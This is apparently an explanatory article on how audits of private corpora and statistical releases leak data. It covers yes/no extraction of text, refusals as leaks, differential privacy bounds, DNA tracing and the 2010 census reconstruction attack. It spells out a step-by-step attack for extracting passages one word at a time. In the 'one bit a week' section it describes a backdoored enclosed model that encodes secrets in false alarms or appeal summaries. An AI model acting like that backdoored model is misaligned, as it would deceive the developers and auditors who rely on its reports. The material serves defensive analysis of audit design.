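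How useful an answer is also depends on what the person asking already knows. In one of Rowstron's tests, the system audited its own paper and code. Ten answers, carrying at most 20 bits, were enough to confirm that the repository contained the exact running time of one experiment, 3,386 seconds. That number has more possible values than one answer can distinguish, but the system had already read it in the paper and only needed to confirm it. A competitor with a good guess about a developer's sources could confirm that guess in a similar way.

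Results from Rinberg and colleagues suggest that ten bits can convey a lot of useful information. A small language model answered questions in mathematics, science and programming, then sent a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about its work. With those ten answers, it solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that only larger models had solved before, depending on the subject. A full answer from the stronger model would have taken thousands of bits.

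However, much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work in order to ask good questions, rather than from the ten bits. When it answered its own questions, it recovered 19% of the problems in one set of school mathematics, compared with 23% when the stronger model answered. In algebra, it did slightly better alone. In 31% of the recovered cases, the stronger model had said yes every time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten answers can transfer much new knowledge, but it is better evidence that the questions matter, because the recovery rate on programming problems rose from 38% to 52% when the stronger model also wrote the questions.

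### Extracting text word by word

An attacker can use binary answers to extract a passage from a document they have never seen. The attacker starts with a phrase that probably occurs in the corpus, such as "my landlord is evicting me because", and asks whether it does. If the answer is yes, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Take a list of possible next words and divide it in half.
2. Ask whether any document contains the phrase followed by a word from the first half.
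3. If the answer is yes, keep the first half. Otherwise, keep the second.
4. Repeat until one word remains, then add it to the phrase and start again.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the attacker needs at most 17 questions to find each word. The attack still works if the phrase occurs in several documents with different continuations. Every question concerns the whole phrase so far, so a correct "yes" means that a real passage continues the phrase in the way the attacker asked about. Correct answers therefore prevent the attacker from joining pieces of different documents, which can happen when a passage is rebuilt from a table of short word sequences. If the enclosed model makes a mistake, the attacker can detect it by asking whether the corpus contains the finished passage.

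Dividing the vocabulary into equal halves wastes questions, because some words are much more likely than others. After "my landlord is evicting me because I lost my", the next word is probably "job", so an attacker would do better to ask about that word first. The theoretical minimum is then an average of one question per bit of the word's entropy.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how much information each letter of English carries by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) gives his range as 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter. If a typical word has five letters and a space, it carries about 3.6 to 6 bits. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) points out that developers essentially train language models to succeed at Shannon's guessing game. With enough preceding text, its models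 often predicted the next character with near certainty. An attacker would therefore need fewer questions per word as the recovered passage grew.

Rinberg and colleagues measured how far a language model could compress real conversations between people and chatbots. Their unit is the token, a word or part of a word. If every token in a vocabulary of 100,277 is equally likely, each takes about 16.6 bits to encode. A general language model reduced this to 18%, or roughly 3 bits, and a version trained further on conversations about similar subjects reduced it to 9%, or roughly 1.5 bits.

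| How the attacker orders the guesses | Bits needed | Text recovered in 40 yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Halving a list of 100,000 words | 17 per word | 2 words |
| As well as Shannon's human guessers | 3.6 to 6 per word | 6 to 11 words |
| With a general language model | About 3 per token | About 13 tokens |
| With a model trained on similar text | About 1.5 per token | About 26 tokens |

The last three rows assume that the attacker can word every question so that yes and no are about equally likely, which often means asking about several words at once. A real attacker would do somewhat worse. The conversations also included chatbot replies, which are probably easier to predict than a person's private writing. But the compressing model was a small one from 2023, and a current model should predict better.

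These averages do not apply equally to all words. A language model saves questions on words that anyone could have guessed, which reveal little, but it saves almost none on a random account number. Many private numbers are short enough to recover anyway. A nine-digit social security number takes at most 30 questions, so a cap of 40 questions per session does not protect it, although the same cap does protect a 256-bit key.

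Anyone who read these questions in order would soon see what the attacker was doing. In Rowstron's design, though, the questions go directly to the enclosed model, and the developer gets the full log only at the end of the session. Rowstron notes that a developer could instead approve each question before the model answers it. This would stop the most obvious version of the attack, but it would add refusal as another possible answer.

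### Refusals are answers

*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, explains a classic example from Kobbi Nissim, one of the two researchers behind the reconstruction theorems. Suppose a program controls access to a database of three people's debts, in thousands of dollars. It refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal how much a particular person owes. Someone asks for the total and learns it is 15. They then ask for the largest of the three debts, and the program refuses.

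The largest debt cannot be less than 5, because three smaller debts could not add up to 15. If it were more than 5, the program could have released it safely, since nobody would know whose debt it was. So the program must have refused because the largest debt is exactly 5. Each person must then owe 5, so the refusal has revealed all three debts.

A refusal can also reveal private values when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, three values lie between 0 and 100, and the program refuses any query whose answer would narrow a value to a range of one unit. It refuses to give the sum of the first two values, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100, because only those sums would narrow the values that much. The program then reports that the second and third values add up to 50. The second value therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two must lie between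 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50. The program gave the second answer because it didn't account for the information revealed by its earlier refusal.

In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing, where "auditing" means checking queries before answering them. The program decides whether to refuse a new question using only that question, the earlier questions and the answers it has already released, not the private data itself. Anyone outside can run the same check and predict the refusal, so they learn nothing new from it.

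In the debt example, the program would consider every set of three debts that adds up to 15. One of these is 5, 5 and 5, for which the largest debt would reveal all three. The program therefore refuses to reveal the largest debt whatever the real debts are, even if they are 1, 4 and 10 and an answer would do no harm. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a later method that prevents refusals from leaking data when queries mix sums, maxima, minima and other aggregates.

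Preventing leaks by refusing queries blocks many more answers when the secrets are yes-or-no facts, as they often are in a corpus. Shmatikov points out that a count over such facts reveals all of them if they all happen to be true. A program that refuses whenever some possible corpus would lead to a breach must therefore refuse every count from the beginning. Checking the real data instead would avoid these blanket refusals, but any remaining refusals would again leak information about the data. A developer can avoid both problems by accepting a small probability of a breach or by adding random noise to the answers.

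Human reviewers face the same problem. If a developer lets an auditor ask whether the corpus contains books from each of nine publishers but refuses the same question about a tenth, the auditor will suspect that the answer is yes. To avoid this, the developer could have someone who does not know what the corpus contains decide in advance which types of question to allow.

Refusals also reveal information, so the bit count should include them. If the developer can refuse a yes-or-no question, there are three possible outcomes, and 40 questions can carry up to 63 bits instead of 40. In Rowstron's system, a refusal would be a fifth outcome and raise the ceiling from 80 bits to about 93. These totals assume that refused questions count towards the cap. If they don't, an auditor can keep submitting questions and learning from the refusals without limit.

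### One bit a week

The blog post *auditor in a box* proposes a recurring audit in which a language model examines the private data inside a trusted execution environment, as in Rowstron's system. The auditor and the developer sign a plan that specifies the inputs, the exact program and the permitted outputs. A simple filter that does not depend on the model's judgement can then limit each run's output to one bit.

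The auditor first visits the developer, sees some of its data and code, and decides which questions to ask, such as whether the developer used certain personal data in training. The auditor then turns the question into a program that runs repeatedly and might release one bit a week, and returns occasionally to check that the program is still connected to the developer's real systems. At one bit a week, stealing a 256-bit key would take almost five years, even if every bit went towards it.

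One bit a week is enough partly because the auditor has already learned a great deal during an in-person visit. The bit limit doesn't cover what the auditor saw there, so the developer still has to trust the auditor with that. The prototype is also far from ready for real secrets. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either party and see both parties' data, and nobody with a reason to break the system has tested it.

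The signed plan does help with refusals. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a similar protocol for monitoring conversations, in which the system never runs a question outside the agreed scope. Such a refusal depends on the question and the plan, not on the data, so it meets the main requirement of simulatable auditing.

The blog post assumes an open model that both sides can inspect. If the enclosed model is closed instead, one side may not trust it, and a false alarm could serve as a signal. Suppose the model is supposed to report whether the developer has broken a rule, but someone has secretly trained it to report a false violation whenever it finds a particular training technique. The developer appeals and wins, but whoever planted the signal has already learned about the technique. Only the one agreed bit left the enclosure,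 but it revealed the answer to a question that the developer never approved.

A possible remedy is to use five models from five companies in different countries and release only the majority verdict. This works well for clear cases, because at least three models would have to collude to turn a unanimous "no violation" into a false alarm. In borderline cases, however, the four honest models may split evenly, which lets a dishonest fifth decide the result. In Rowstron's test, more than a quarter of the answers to the code-only questions changed between runs, which suggests that borderline cases may be common.

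The appeals process could make such signals easier to hide. *Auditor in a box* suggests tuning the model to miss fewer violations, even if it raises more false alarms, because the developer can appeal them. But a deliberate false alarm attracts less suspicion when false alarms are common. Successful appeals also produce a public record with a short summary written by the enclosed model, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." If the model could choose any four words from a vocabulary of 100,000, the summary could carry up to 66 bits, more than a year of weekly answers.

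## What differential privacy guarantees and where it stops

A cap on bits limits how much leaves the corpus, but a single bit can still reveal that one person's conversation is in it. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the answers. The developer adds random noise to each answer so that the results look much the same with or without that record.

### The definition

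Two corpora are neighbours if one of them is the other with a single record added or removed. Let *M* be the procedure that turns a corpus into a released answer, including its random noise. *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbours *x* and *x′* and every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) is in *S*].

Under ε-differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10. If ε is 0, the answers do not depend on the corpus, so they are perfectly private but useless.

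A looser version, (ε,δ)-differential privacy, adds a small allowance δ:

Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) is in *S*] + δ.

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes δ as a failure probability, which might be one in a million or less when ε is about 1. According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies these definitions to the 2020 US census, people often misinterpret δ.

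Whether δ is small enough depends on the size of the corpus. Suppose a developer picks 20 documents at random from 200,000 and publishes them in full. Each document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being published, so this satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001. Even a δ of one in a million would allow a one-in-five chance of publishing a document in full. Adding noise to counts does not fail in this way, but a developer who states only ε and δ has not ruled out such a failure.

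### Adding noise to a count

Adding or removing one document changes a count by at most 1. The Laplace mechanism hides this change by adding to the count a random number *z* with probability density proportional to exp(−|*z*|/*b*). The scale *b* is the average size of the noise.

For a single count, a scale of 1/ε is enough. Suppose the true count is *c* in one corpus and *c* + 1 in its neighbour, and the released answer is *y*. The ratio of the two probability densities at *y* is

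exp(−ε|*y* − *c*|) ÷ exp(−ε|*y* − *c* − 1|) = exp(ε(|*y* − *c* − 1| − |*y* − *c*|)).

The distances from *y* to *c* and from *y* to *c* + 1 differ by at most 1, so the ratio lies between e^−ε and e^ε, as the definition requires.

Laplace noise stays within three times its scale about 95% of the time. At ε = 1, the scale is 1, so a count is usually off by no more than 3 documents. That much noise is still enough to spoil differencing. In the earlier bankruptcy example, the true counts were 4,183 and 4,182. If each gets independent noise, the difference between the released counts has a standard deviation of 2, which hides the true difference of 1.

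The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, and no calculation on the released answers can weaken it. A developer can therefore round a noisy count, or use it to answer a yes-or-no question such as "are there more than 20 documents?", without using more of the privacy budget. The guarantee depends on the software generating the noise correctly, which it sometimes does not.

### What an attacker can still infer

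Suppose an attacker has a guess about one record, and before seeing any answer the guess has probability *p* of being right. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, prove that an answer with ε-differential privacy can raise this probability to at most

e^ε ÷ (e^ε − 1 + 1/*p*).

The table applies this formula to a single noisy count. The last column is for a random nine-digit number, which an attacker could otherwise guess with a 1 in a billion chance.

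| ε | Error in the count, 95% of the time | A 50% belief can rise to | A 1 in 1,000 belief can rise to | Chance of guessing the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Up to 30 | 52% | 0.11% | 1 in 905 million |
| 1 | Up to 3 | 73% | 0.27% | 1 in 368 million |
| 10 | Up to 0.3 | 99.995% | 96% | 1 in 45,000 |

An attacker can come close to these limits. If they know every other record and think there is an even chance that the last one is present, they can guess correctly from a count at ε = 1 about 70% of the time. At ε = 10, rounding the answer gives the exact count more than 99% of the time.

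*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* also expresses the guarantee as a limit on statistical tests. At ε = 1, if an attacker's test for a record has a 5% false alarm rate, it can detect the record at most 14% of the time when the record is present.

The same limit applies to an honest auditor. A publisher asking whether its novel is in the corpus is asking about one record, and at ε = 1 the answer is unreliable by design. Differential privacy suits questions about large groups of documents. A copyright audit for a particular book needs an exact answer, which the developer would have to give outside the guarantee.

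Opinions differ on whether a large ε gives any useful protection. Swanberg and colleagues observe that many real systems use settings that formally guarantee almost nothing against the strongest attacker, yet the best known attacks fail once the attacker knows a little less. The table may explain this, since at ε = 10 a random number is still hard to guess, but an attacker who already has a plausible suspicion can confirm it.

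Swanberg and colleagues measured this effect for different kinds of secret, with δ at 1 in 100,000. They asked what ε would stop an attacker from closing more than 5% of the gap between their initial chance of success and certainty. For a random nine-digit number, an ε of 17.8 was enough. But people often choose passwords such as 123456789, and protecting the most common nine-digit password required an ε of 0.25. Protecting the most easily guessed names in a set of company emails required an ε of 2.37. To choose a sensible ε, a developer therefore has to consider how easily someone could guess the secret.

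### Many questions on one budget

When a developer gives several independently noisy answers, the privacy losses add up, a rule called basic composition. The probability of a set of answers is the product of the individual probabilities, so the factors e^ε multiply and their exponents add. If a total budget of ε is split equally among *k* counts, each gets ε/*k* and needs noise of scale *k*/ε.

Ignoring the rule could expose exact counts. Suppose an auditor submits the same query 100 times and the developer adds fresh noise of scale 1 each time, for a total ε of 100. The average of the answers has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the auditor can round it to get the exact count.

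Steinke shows that basic composition is the best possible rule when δ is 0. In the worst case, one document raises all *k* counts by 1 and every noise value is positive, so every answer is evidence that the document is present. But the chance of such noise is only 1 in 2^*k*. Normally some answers are evidence that the document is present and others that it is absent, so the evidence partly cancels.

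Advanced composition takes advantage of this by using δ to set aside the rare bad cases. If each of *k* answers has a privacy loss of ε₀, the total is at most

ε = ½*k*ε₀² + ε₀√(2*k* ln(1/δ)).

When ε₀ is small, the second term dominates, and it grows with the square root of *k* rather than with *k* itself.

EleutherAI's search flagged about 60 documents among 200,000. If the developer releases that count as one of 10,000, with a total ε of 1, basic composition gives each count an ε₀ of 0.0001 and noise of scale 1/ε₀, or 10,000. Advanced composition with δ at one in a million raises ε₀ to about 0.00187, which reduces the scale to about 535.

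| Counts sharing ε = 1 | Scale, basic | Scale, advanced | Released value of a true 60, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 57 to 63 |
| 10 | 10 | 17 | 30 to 90 |
| 40 | 40 | 34 | −41 to 161 |
| 100 | 100 | 54 | −100 to 220 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 169 | −447 to 567 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 535 | −1,543 to 1,663 |

The last column uses whichever scale is smaller. The noise barely obscures the 60 with a single count and overwhelms it with 10,000. Even with 40 counts, the number of questions in one of Rowstron's sessions, an auditor could not reliably tell 60 documents from none.

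The relative error is much smaller for broad questions. If half of the corpus is in English, an error of 1,600 documents is only 0.8% of the total.

Replacing Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, helps a little. For 10,000 counts, Steinke's exact formula for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of about 420, compared with about 760 for the Laplace noise in the table, and either would obscure a count of 60.

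Choosing different questions can help far more. Suppose the developer divides the corpus into 10,000 non-overlapping categories and releases the number of documents in each. Adding or removing a document changes only one of these counts, so noise of scale 1 protects all 10,000 at a total ε of 1. The noise has to match the total change one document can cause across all the answers. When categories overlap, as they do in most keyword searches, one document may change many counts.

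The composition rules still hold if the auditor chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. They also cover separate auditors who pool their results, provided the developer adds up everything it has released to all of them.

### Why accurate averages expose records

The reconstruction attacks described earlier need counts over many different subsets, but enough averages over a single group can also expose a record. A tracing attack uses many published averages to work out whether a known record was among those averaged. The first practical demonstration came from genetics.

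Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to find out whether a particular person's DNA was in a mixture from many people. They used positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each position, they compared three numbers: the person's own value *Y* (0, ½ or 1), the frequency *P* of one variant in a reference population, and its frequency *M* in the mixture. They then computed

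*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|.

*D* is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. If *Y* is 1, *P* is 0.30 and *M* is 0.31, then *D* is 0.01, which means almost nothing by itself. Over tens of thousands of positions, however, *D* averages about zero for someone outside the mixture and a positive number for someone in it.

In simulations, 10,000 to 50,000 positions were enough to detect a person who had contributed 10% to 0.1% of the DNA. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, the team identified every contributor with no false positives. The method requires a reference population with similar ancestry to the mixture, because otherwise *D* could reflect ancestry rather than membership.

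Medical researchers had been publishing such frequencies because they assumed that averages hid the participants. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) reports that two major funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, responded by closing public access even to the aggregates. *Potential risks and solutions for sharing genome summary data from African populations* reports that the NIH reversed this policy in 2018, after concluding that most of those it had consulted thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The new policy allowed exceptions for groups that might face stigma.

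The attacker must already have the target's DNA, so the attack reveals whether the target is in the dataset, not their genome. Similarly, someone using published word frequencies to test whether a document is in a dataset would need a copy of the document, as a publisher would have of its own novel.

A rough calculation shows when this attack could work on a corpus. Suppose the developer releases exact averages of *d* independent yes-or-no attributes over *n* documents. The signal from an included document exceeds the chance variation by a factor of about √(*d*/*n*). For a factor of five, which would make a false alarm very unlikely, the attacker needs 25 averages per document. That is 5 million averages for a corpus of 200,000 documents, but only 1,500 for the 60 flagged documents. Since words in a document are not independent, a real attack would need more averages. Even so, a table of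 the share of flagged documents containing each of several thousand words could reveal whether a particular document was among them.

Adding noise raises the number of averages an attacker needs, but it can help only so much if the answers are to stay accurate. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan proved this in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013), using a method for identifying film pirates. A distributor hides a different string of bits, called a codeword, in each copy of a film. Pirates may combine several copies to disguise their source, but wherever all their copies have the same bit, the combined copy must have it too. A well-designed set of codewords, called a fingerprinting code, still lets the distributor identify at least one of the pirates.

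The proof turns this into an attack on averages:

1. Build a database in which each record is one codeword.
2. Ask for the average of every column, and suppose each answer is within 1/3 of the truth.
3. Round each answer to 0 or 1. If every record has a 1 in some column, the true average is 1, so the answer rounds to 1. The same is true of 0.
4. The rounded answers now look like a pirated copy made from the records, so the tracing method identifies a record in the database.

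Differential privacy prevents anyone from identifying a record so reliably, so no differentially private method can give answers this accurate. The best codes for *n* records have about *n*² bits, so a differentially private method can estimate *d* averages to within 1/3 only if there are at least about √*d* records. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is about 3,600 averages for the 60 flagged documents and 40 billion for the whole corpus. An audit is unlikely to involve 40 billion averages, but a single table of word frequencies could contain more than 3,600.

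Steinke proves a related bound for more accurate answers. At ε = 1, once the number of answers *k* is at least about 590 times the number of records, the typical error in a count must be at least √*k*/27 for some corpora, up to a ceiling of a tenth of the records. The noise that advanced composition requires also grows with √*k*, so no method can avoid that growth in general. But at ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, that noise is more than a hundred times the lower bound, which leaves room for improvement.

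Some methods do much better on related questions. Bun and colleagues describe one that can accurately answer a very large number of questions when each record has few attributes. It is less useful for text because a document has as many attributes as there are searchable words or phrases.

### Repeated questions and varied ones

Two sets of answers with the same total ε can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* using the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on the error of an unbiased estimate.

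The first case is a noisy form of differencing. An attacker wants to know a number in one record, such as the length of a document, and receives noisy averages for a group with and without that record. The developer divides a fixed total privacy budget among *L* releases of these two averages.

Releasing each average *L* times lets the attacker average the copies, which cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of *L*. But under basic composition, each release gets a smaller share of the budget, and the variance of its noise grows slightly faster than *L*², so more copies leave the attacker worse off. Under tighter accounting for Gaussian noise, the variance grows only in proportion to *L*, and the two effects cancel out. The copies don't help in either case because they all measure the same difference.

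Different questions can reveal new information. Zhang and colleagues studied averages of successive powers of the values and smoothed counts of values above a threshold. With enough of these, an attacker can estimate the full list of values in a group, though not which record has which value. Beyond a certain number of questions, the extra noise usually harms the attacker's estimates more than the new information improves them. Values that are close together are especially hard to separate.

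The analysis supports reviewing which questions auditors ask as well as how much privacy budget they use, but it does not establish how many questions are safe. The results describe the error of unbiased estimates near a particular true value under Gaussian noise, and a biased estimate can sometimes have lower error. They do not cover exact counts of categories, which are among the most common audit questions.

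### Reconstructing many records at once

The formula for guessing one secret extends to a whole table. Swanberg and colleagues prove that the number of records an attacker reconstructs from answers with ε-differential privacy is, in effect, no greater than the number of heads in independent tosses of weighted coins, one for each record. The formula gives each coin's probability of heads.

If 100 people each have a yes-or-no secret with even odds, an attacker at ε = 1 could get at most 73 right on average, compared with 50 by guessing. If each secret is instead a random nine-digit number, the expected number the attacker recovers is at most about 0.002, even at ε = 10. The same guarantee can allow an attacker to learn a little about many people while making it very unlikely that they recover any long, random secret.

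To compare the bounds with a real attack, Swanberg and colleagues generated 100 records that resembled responses to the American Community Survey. They published noisy counts for combinations of three attributes, at ε = 1, and gave the attacker all but one column. Someone who knew only the general pattern of the data could guess a person's sex correctly 56% of the time. The attack raised this to 65%, below the bound of 84%. In a separate test at ε = 3, the attack did no better than informed guessing when recovering more than five columns.

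Without noise, the attack recovered every entry in the columns tested, so the noise helped. But Swanberg and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap exists partly because such attacks were designed for exact data. A better attack might come closer to the bound, so a developer shouldn't treat the 65% as a measure of safety.

These bounds also assume that the attacker's uncertainty about each record is independent of the others. Documents in a corpus often quote, copy or describe one another, so this assumption is doubtful for text.

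### What counts as one record

All the calculations so far treat one document as the protected unit, the thing whose addition or removal the noise has to hide. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* warns that the protected unit may not correspond to a person, which makes a guarantee harder to interpret. In a corpus, the unit could be a document, everything by one author, or everything from one source.

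Protecting single documents is the easiest choice. It is a form of *event-level privacy*, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines in its glossary as protecting one event, such as a transaction or a row. The definition comes from *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

This choice gives little protection to people who wrote many documents. Suppose one person wrote 20 of the 60 flagged documents. Their presence raises the count from 40 to 60, and noise of scale 1 hides almost none of that change. An attacker could conclude with near certainty that a large contributor was present, even though the developer correctly applied ε = 1 to every document.

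Group privacy describes how the guarantee weakens. If *k* documents belong together, ε-differential privacy for each becomes *k*ε for the group. The allowance δ grows even faster. By a formula in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015), when ε is 1, a group of *k* documents has an allowance of

δ × (e^*k* − 1) ÷ (e − 1).

If ε is 1 and δ is one in a million for a single document, then ε is 10 and δ is about 1.3% for a group of ten documents. For 15 documents, the formula gives a δ greater than 1, so there is no guarantee.

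To protect authors directly, a developer has to limit how many documents each can contribute and add enough noise to hide all of one author's documents. With a limit of 20, a single count at ε = 1 needs noise of scale 20. The flagged total of 60 would then usually come out somewhere between 0 and 120. A lower limit needs less noise but leaves out more of prolific authors' work, which may matter if the auditor is looking for dangerous material from a few specialists. The developer also has to know who wrote what, but web pages often lack reliable author information, and the same person may write under several names.

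Protecting a whole source is usually impractical. If a website could supply 5,000 documents, hiding its presence in one count at ε = 1 would require noise of scale 5,000. A developer who protects only documents or authors therefore leaves facts about the corpus exposed, such as whether it includes a particular website.

Duplicates cause a different problem when many authors post the same private text. If 30 people post the same leaked letter, removing one person's posts leaves 29 copies, so even a guarantee for authors does not protect the letter or the person who originally wrote it. Swanberg and colleagues note that language models can reveal private data for a similar reason, when similar data appears elsewhere in the training set. Differential privacy limits what the answers reveal because of one unit's presence, but someone can still learn a fact about a person if other people's documents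 also contain it.

Near-copies can also mislead an attacker. When Homer and colleagues tested mixtures of DNA from only two people, close relatives of a contributor appeared to be partly present. Someone running a tracing attack on a corpus could similarly mistake an earlier draft for the final version. This error does little to protect the author if both drafts contain the same secret.

Removing duplicates before counting helps, but the developer has to do it carefully. If the developer keeps one copy of each identical text, adding a document still changes the count by at most 1. But if the developer discards every document that closely resembles another, adding a single template could remove 50 letters that were each similar to the template but not to one another. The count would fall by 50, and noise of scale 1 would no longer hide the template's presence.

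## The reconstruction of the 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau published its 2010 census results without the random noise that differential privacy requires. It released more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people, nearly 500 for each person, in 180 sets of tables. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct the underlying records from a small part of this release. Their attack is the largest test so far of the kind of reconstruction that Dinur and Nissim's theorems predict.

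All the researchers were Bureau employees or contractors at the time, so they could check their results against the confidential answers. They also had a stake in the outcome, because the attack was part of the Bureau's case for changing its methods in 2020.

### What the Bureau published and what it withheld

Most of the tables described census blocks, the smallest areas in the census. About 6.2 million blocks had residents in 2010. These blocks averaged 50 people each, and some had only one.

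The Census Bureau had stricter rules for individual records than for tables. It released only a 10% sample of the records, and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. But it published tables from the same file for every census block, because it assumed that combining people's data hid the individuals. If anyone could turn the tables back into records, the stricter rules would protect very little.

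The tables had one other protection, record swapping. Before counting, the Bureau exchanged the locations of selected households, so that some people's answers appeared in a block where they did not live. It targeted households with unusual members. The swapped file still matched the original answers on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity for 96.4% of records, though for only 74% in blocks with fewer than ten residents. Because the Bureau computed the tables from the swapped file, an attack on the tables can directly recover only that file.

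### Rebuilding one block

The attack used 34 tables, some for blocks and some for tracts, which are larger areas made up of blocks. It turned each published number into an equation. For example, if a table reports one White man aged 67 to 69 in a block, the list of that block's residents must contain exactly one such record. A solver then searched for a list of people that would reproduce every number. This resembles the linear programming attack described earlier, except that the solver can only use whole numbers of people, so its solution needs no rounding.

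One of the published examples is a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. Four kinds of table are enough to rebuild it:

| Published table | What it shows for this block | What the attacker can fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Sex by age | Six males and ten females, each with an age or age range | 16 records with sex and age |
| Hispanic origin | No Hispanic residents | Ethnicity on all 16 records |
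| Race | Four White residents, twelve Black, nobody else | Each record is one or the other |
| Sex by age, White residents only | One man aged 67–69, one woman aged 55–59, two women aged 70–74 | Race on all 16 records |

The last step works by elimination. Four of the records belong to White residents, so the other twelve must belong to Black residents. No other list of 16 people fits the tables.

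Reconstruction produces records without names, and matching names to them is a separate step called reidentification. The block has only one man aged 67 to 69, so anyone who knows his name, address and age can find his record and learn his race. But the block has three women aged 55 to 59, one White and two Black. The attacker has reconstructed their records exactly but still cannot tell which record belongs to which woman.

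The age ranges arise because the Bureau published single years of age for tracts but mostly ranges for blocks. Combining the block tables gives 38 age groups: single years from 0 to 21, then ranges of two to five years, and everyone aged 85 or over. An attacker can read the number of males and females in each group directly from two tables, so the attacker only has to solve for race and ethnicity. The reconstructed records matched the original answers 91.9% of the time when ages were compared by group, but only 46.6% of the time when exact ages had to match.

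### How much the tables determined

A list that fits the tables may not be the right one, so Abowd and colleagues calculated, for each block, how much two lists could differ if both fitted every table. If the maximum difference is zero, only one list is possible. The calculation uses only published data, so an outside attacker can also use it to tell which blocks they have reconstructed exactly.

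In 70% of populated blocks, only one list was possible. These blocks had 97 million residents, or only 31% of the population, because small blocks are easier to solve. The solved blocks averaged 22 residents, and the others averaged 114. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the records in any possible list could differ from the swapped file, and with ages in groups they could differ only in race or ethnicity.

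An earlier version of the attack used 32 tables and solved 65% of blocks. Adding two tables about race raised this to 70% and determined the records of another 14.3 million people. Neither table would have looked especially dangerous to someone reviewing it on its own.

The whole attack used about 5 billion independent statistics for populated areas, or 16 per person. This is close to the 20 random counts per record in the second Dinur-Nissim theorem, although the Bureau chose its tables to be useful to the public.

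An attacker who solves a block can be certain of its records in the swapped file, but not of what its residents told the Bureau, because a swap may have replaced one household's answers with another's.

### From records to names

To put names to the records, an attacker needs another file that lists people by name, address, sex and date of birth. Abowd and colleagues tested two such files. The first combined data that the Bureau had bought from four commercial suppliers around 2010. Only 37% of its usable entries agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group. The second used identifying details from the census itself, without race or ethnicity, to represent an attacker with excellent information.

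For each person in the file, the attack looked for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, and copied that record's race and ethnicity. The researchers checked these guesses against the original answers. With the purchased data, the attack made 166.1 million guesses, of which 68.5 million (41%) were right. With census-quality data, it made 267.8 million, of which 208.5 million (78%) were right.

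The best-known result concerns a smaller group, the 3.4 million people most exposed to the attack. Each lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction, was the only person there of their sex and age group, and differed in race or ethnicity from the block's most common answer. The article's abstract gives the attack's accuracy for this group as 95%.

That figure is a share of the guesses, not of the people. With census-quality data, the attack found a matching record for 2.42 million of the 3.36 million people and was right about 2.30 million, or 68% of the group. Swapping had presumably moved most of the others' records to another block, so it gave some protection to the people it was meant to protect. With the purchased data, the group shrinks to 908,000 people, and the attack was right about 560,000 of them.

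A real attacker could not reproduce the 95% exactly. The researchers used the original answers to decide who differed from their neighbours, and they kept only the purchased entries that placed the person in the right block. An attacker would have to pick targets using the reconstructed records, some of which belong to swapped households, and would not know which purchased addresses were out of date. The result is good evidence that the tables exposed these people's answers, but it does not measure how often a practical attack with purchased data would succeed.

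### Would guessing work as well?

The Bureau released early results in 2019 as national match rates. Ruggles and Van Riper (2022), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, compared this to running a clinical trial without a control group. They simulated people with random ages and sexes and found that about half would match someone in the block by chance. Abowd and colleagues object that the simulation allowed many simulated people to match the same real person, which inflates the rate. But they also added two control groups, and the results for the population as a whole largely support Ruggles and Van Riper.

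| Source of the guess | Everyone, purchased data | Everyone, census-quality data | Most exposed people, census-quality data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Most common answer in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random choice in proportion to the block's answers | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.2% |
| Original census records | 49.4% | 86.1% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of guesses that were right. With purchased data, an attacker who ignored the reconstruction and always guessed the block's most common race and ethnicity would have been right more often overall. The national rates are therefore almost useless for judging whether the tables exposed anyone, and Ruggles and Van Riper were right to reject them as evidence of a threat.

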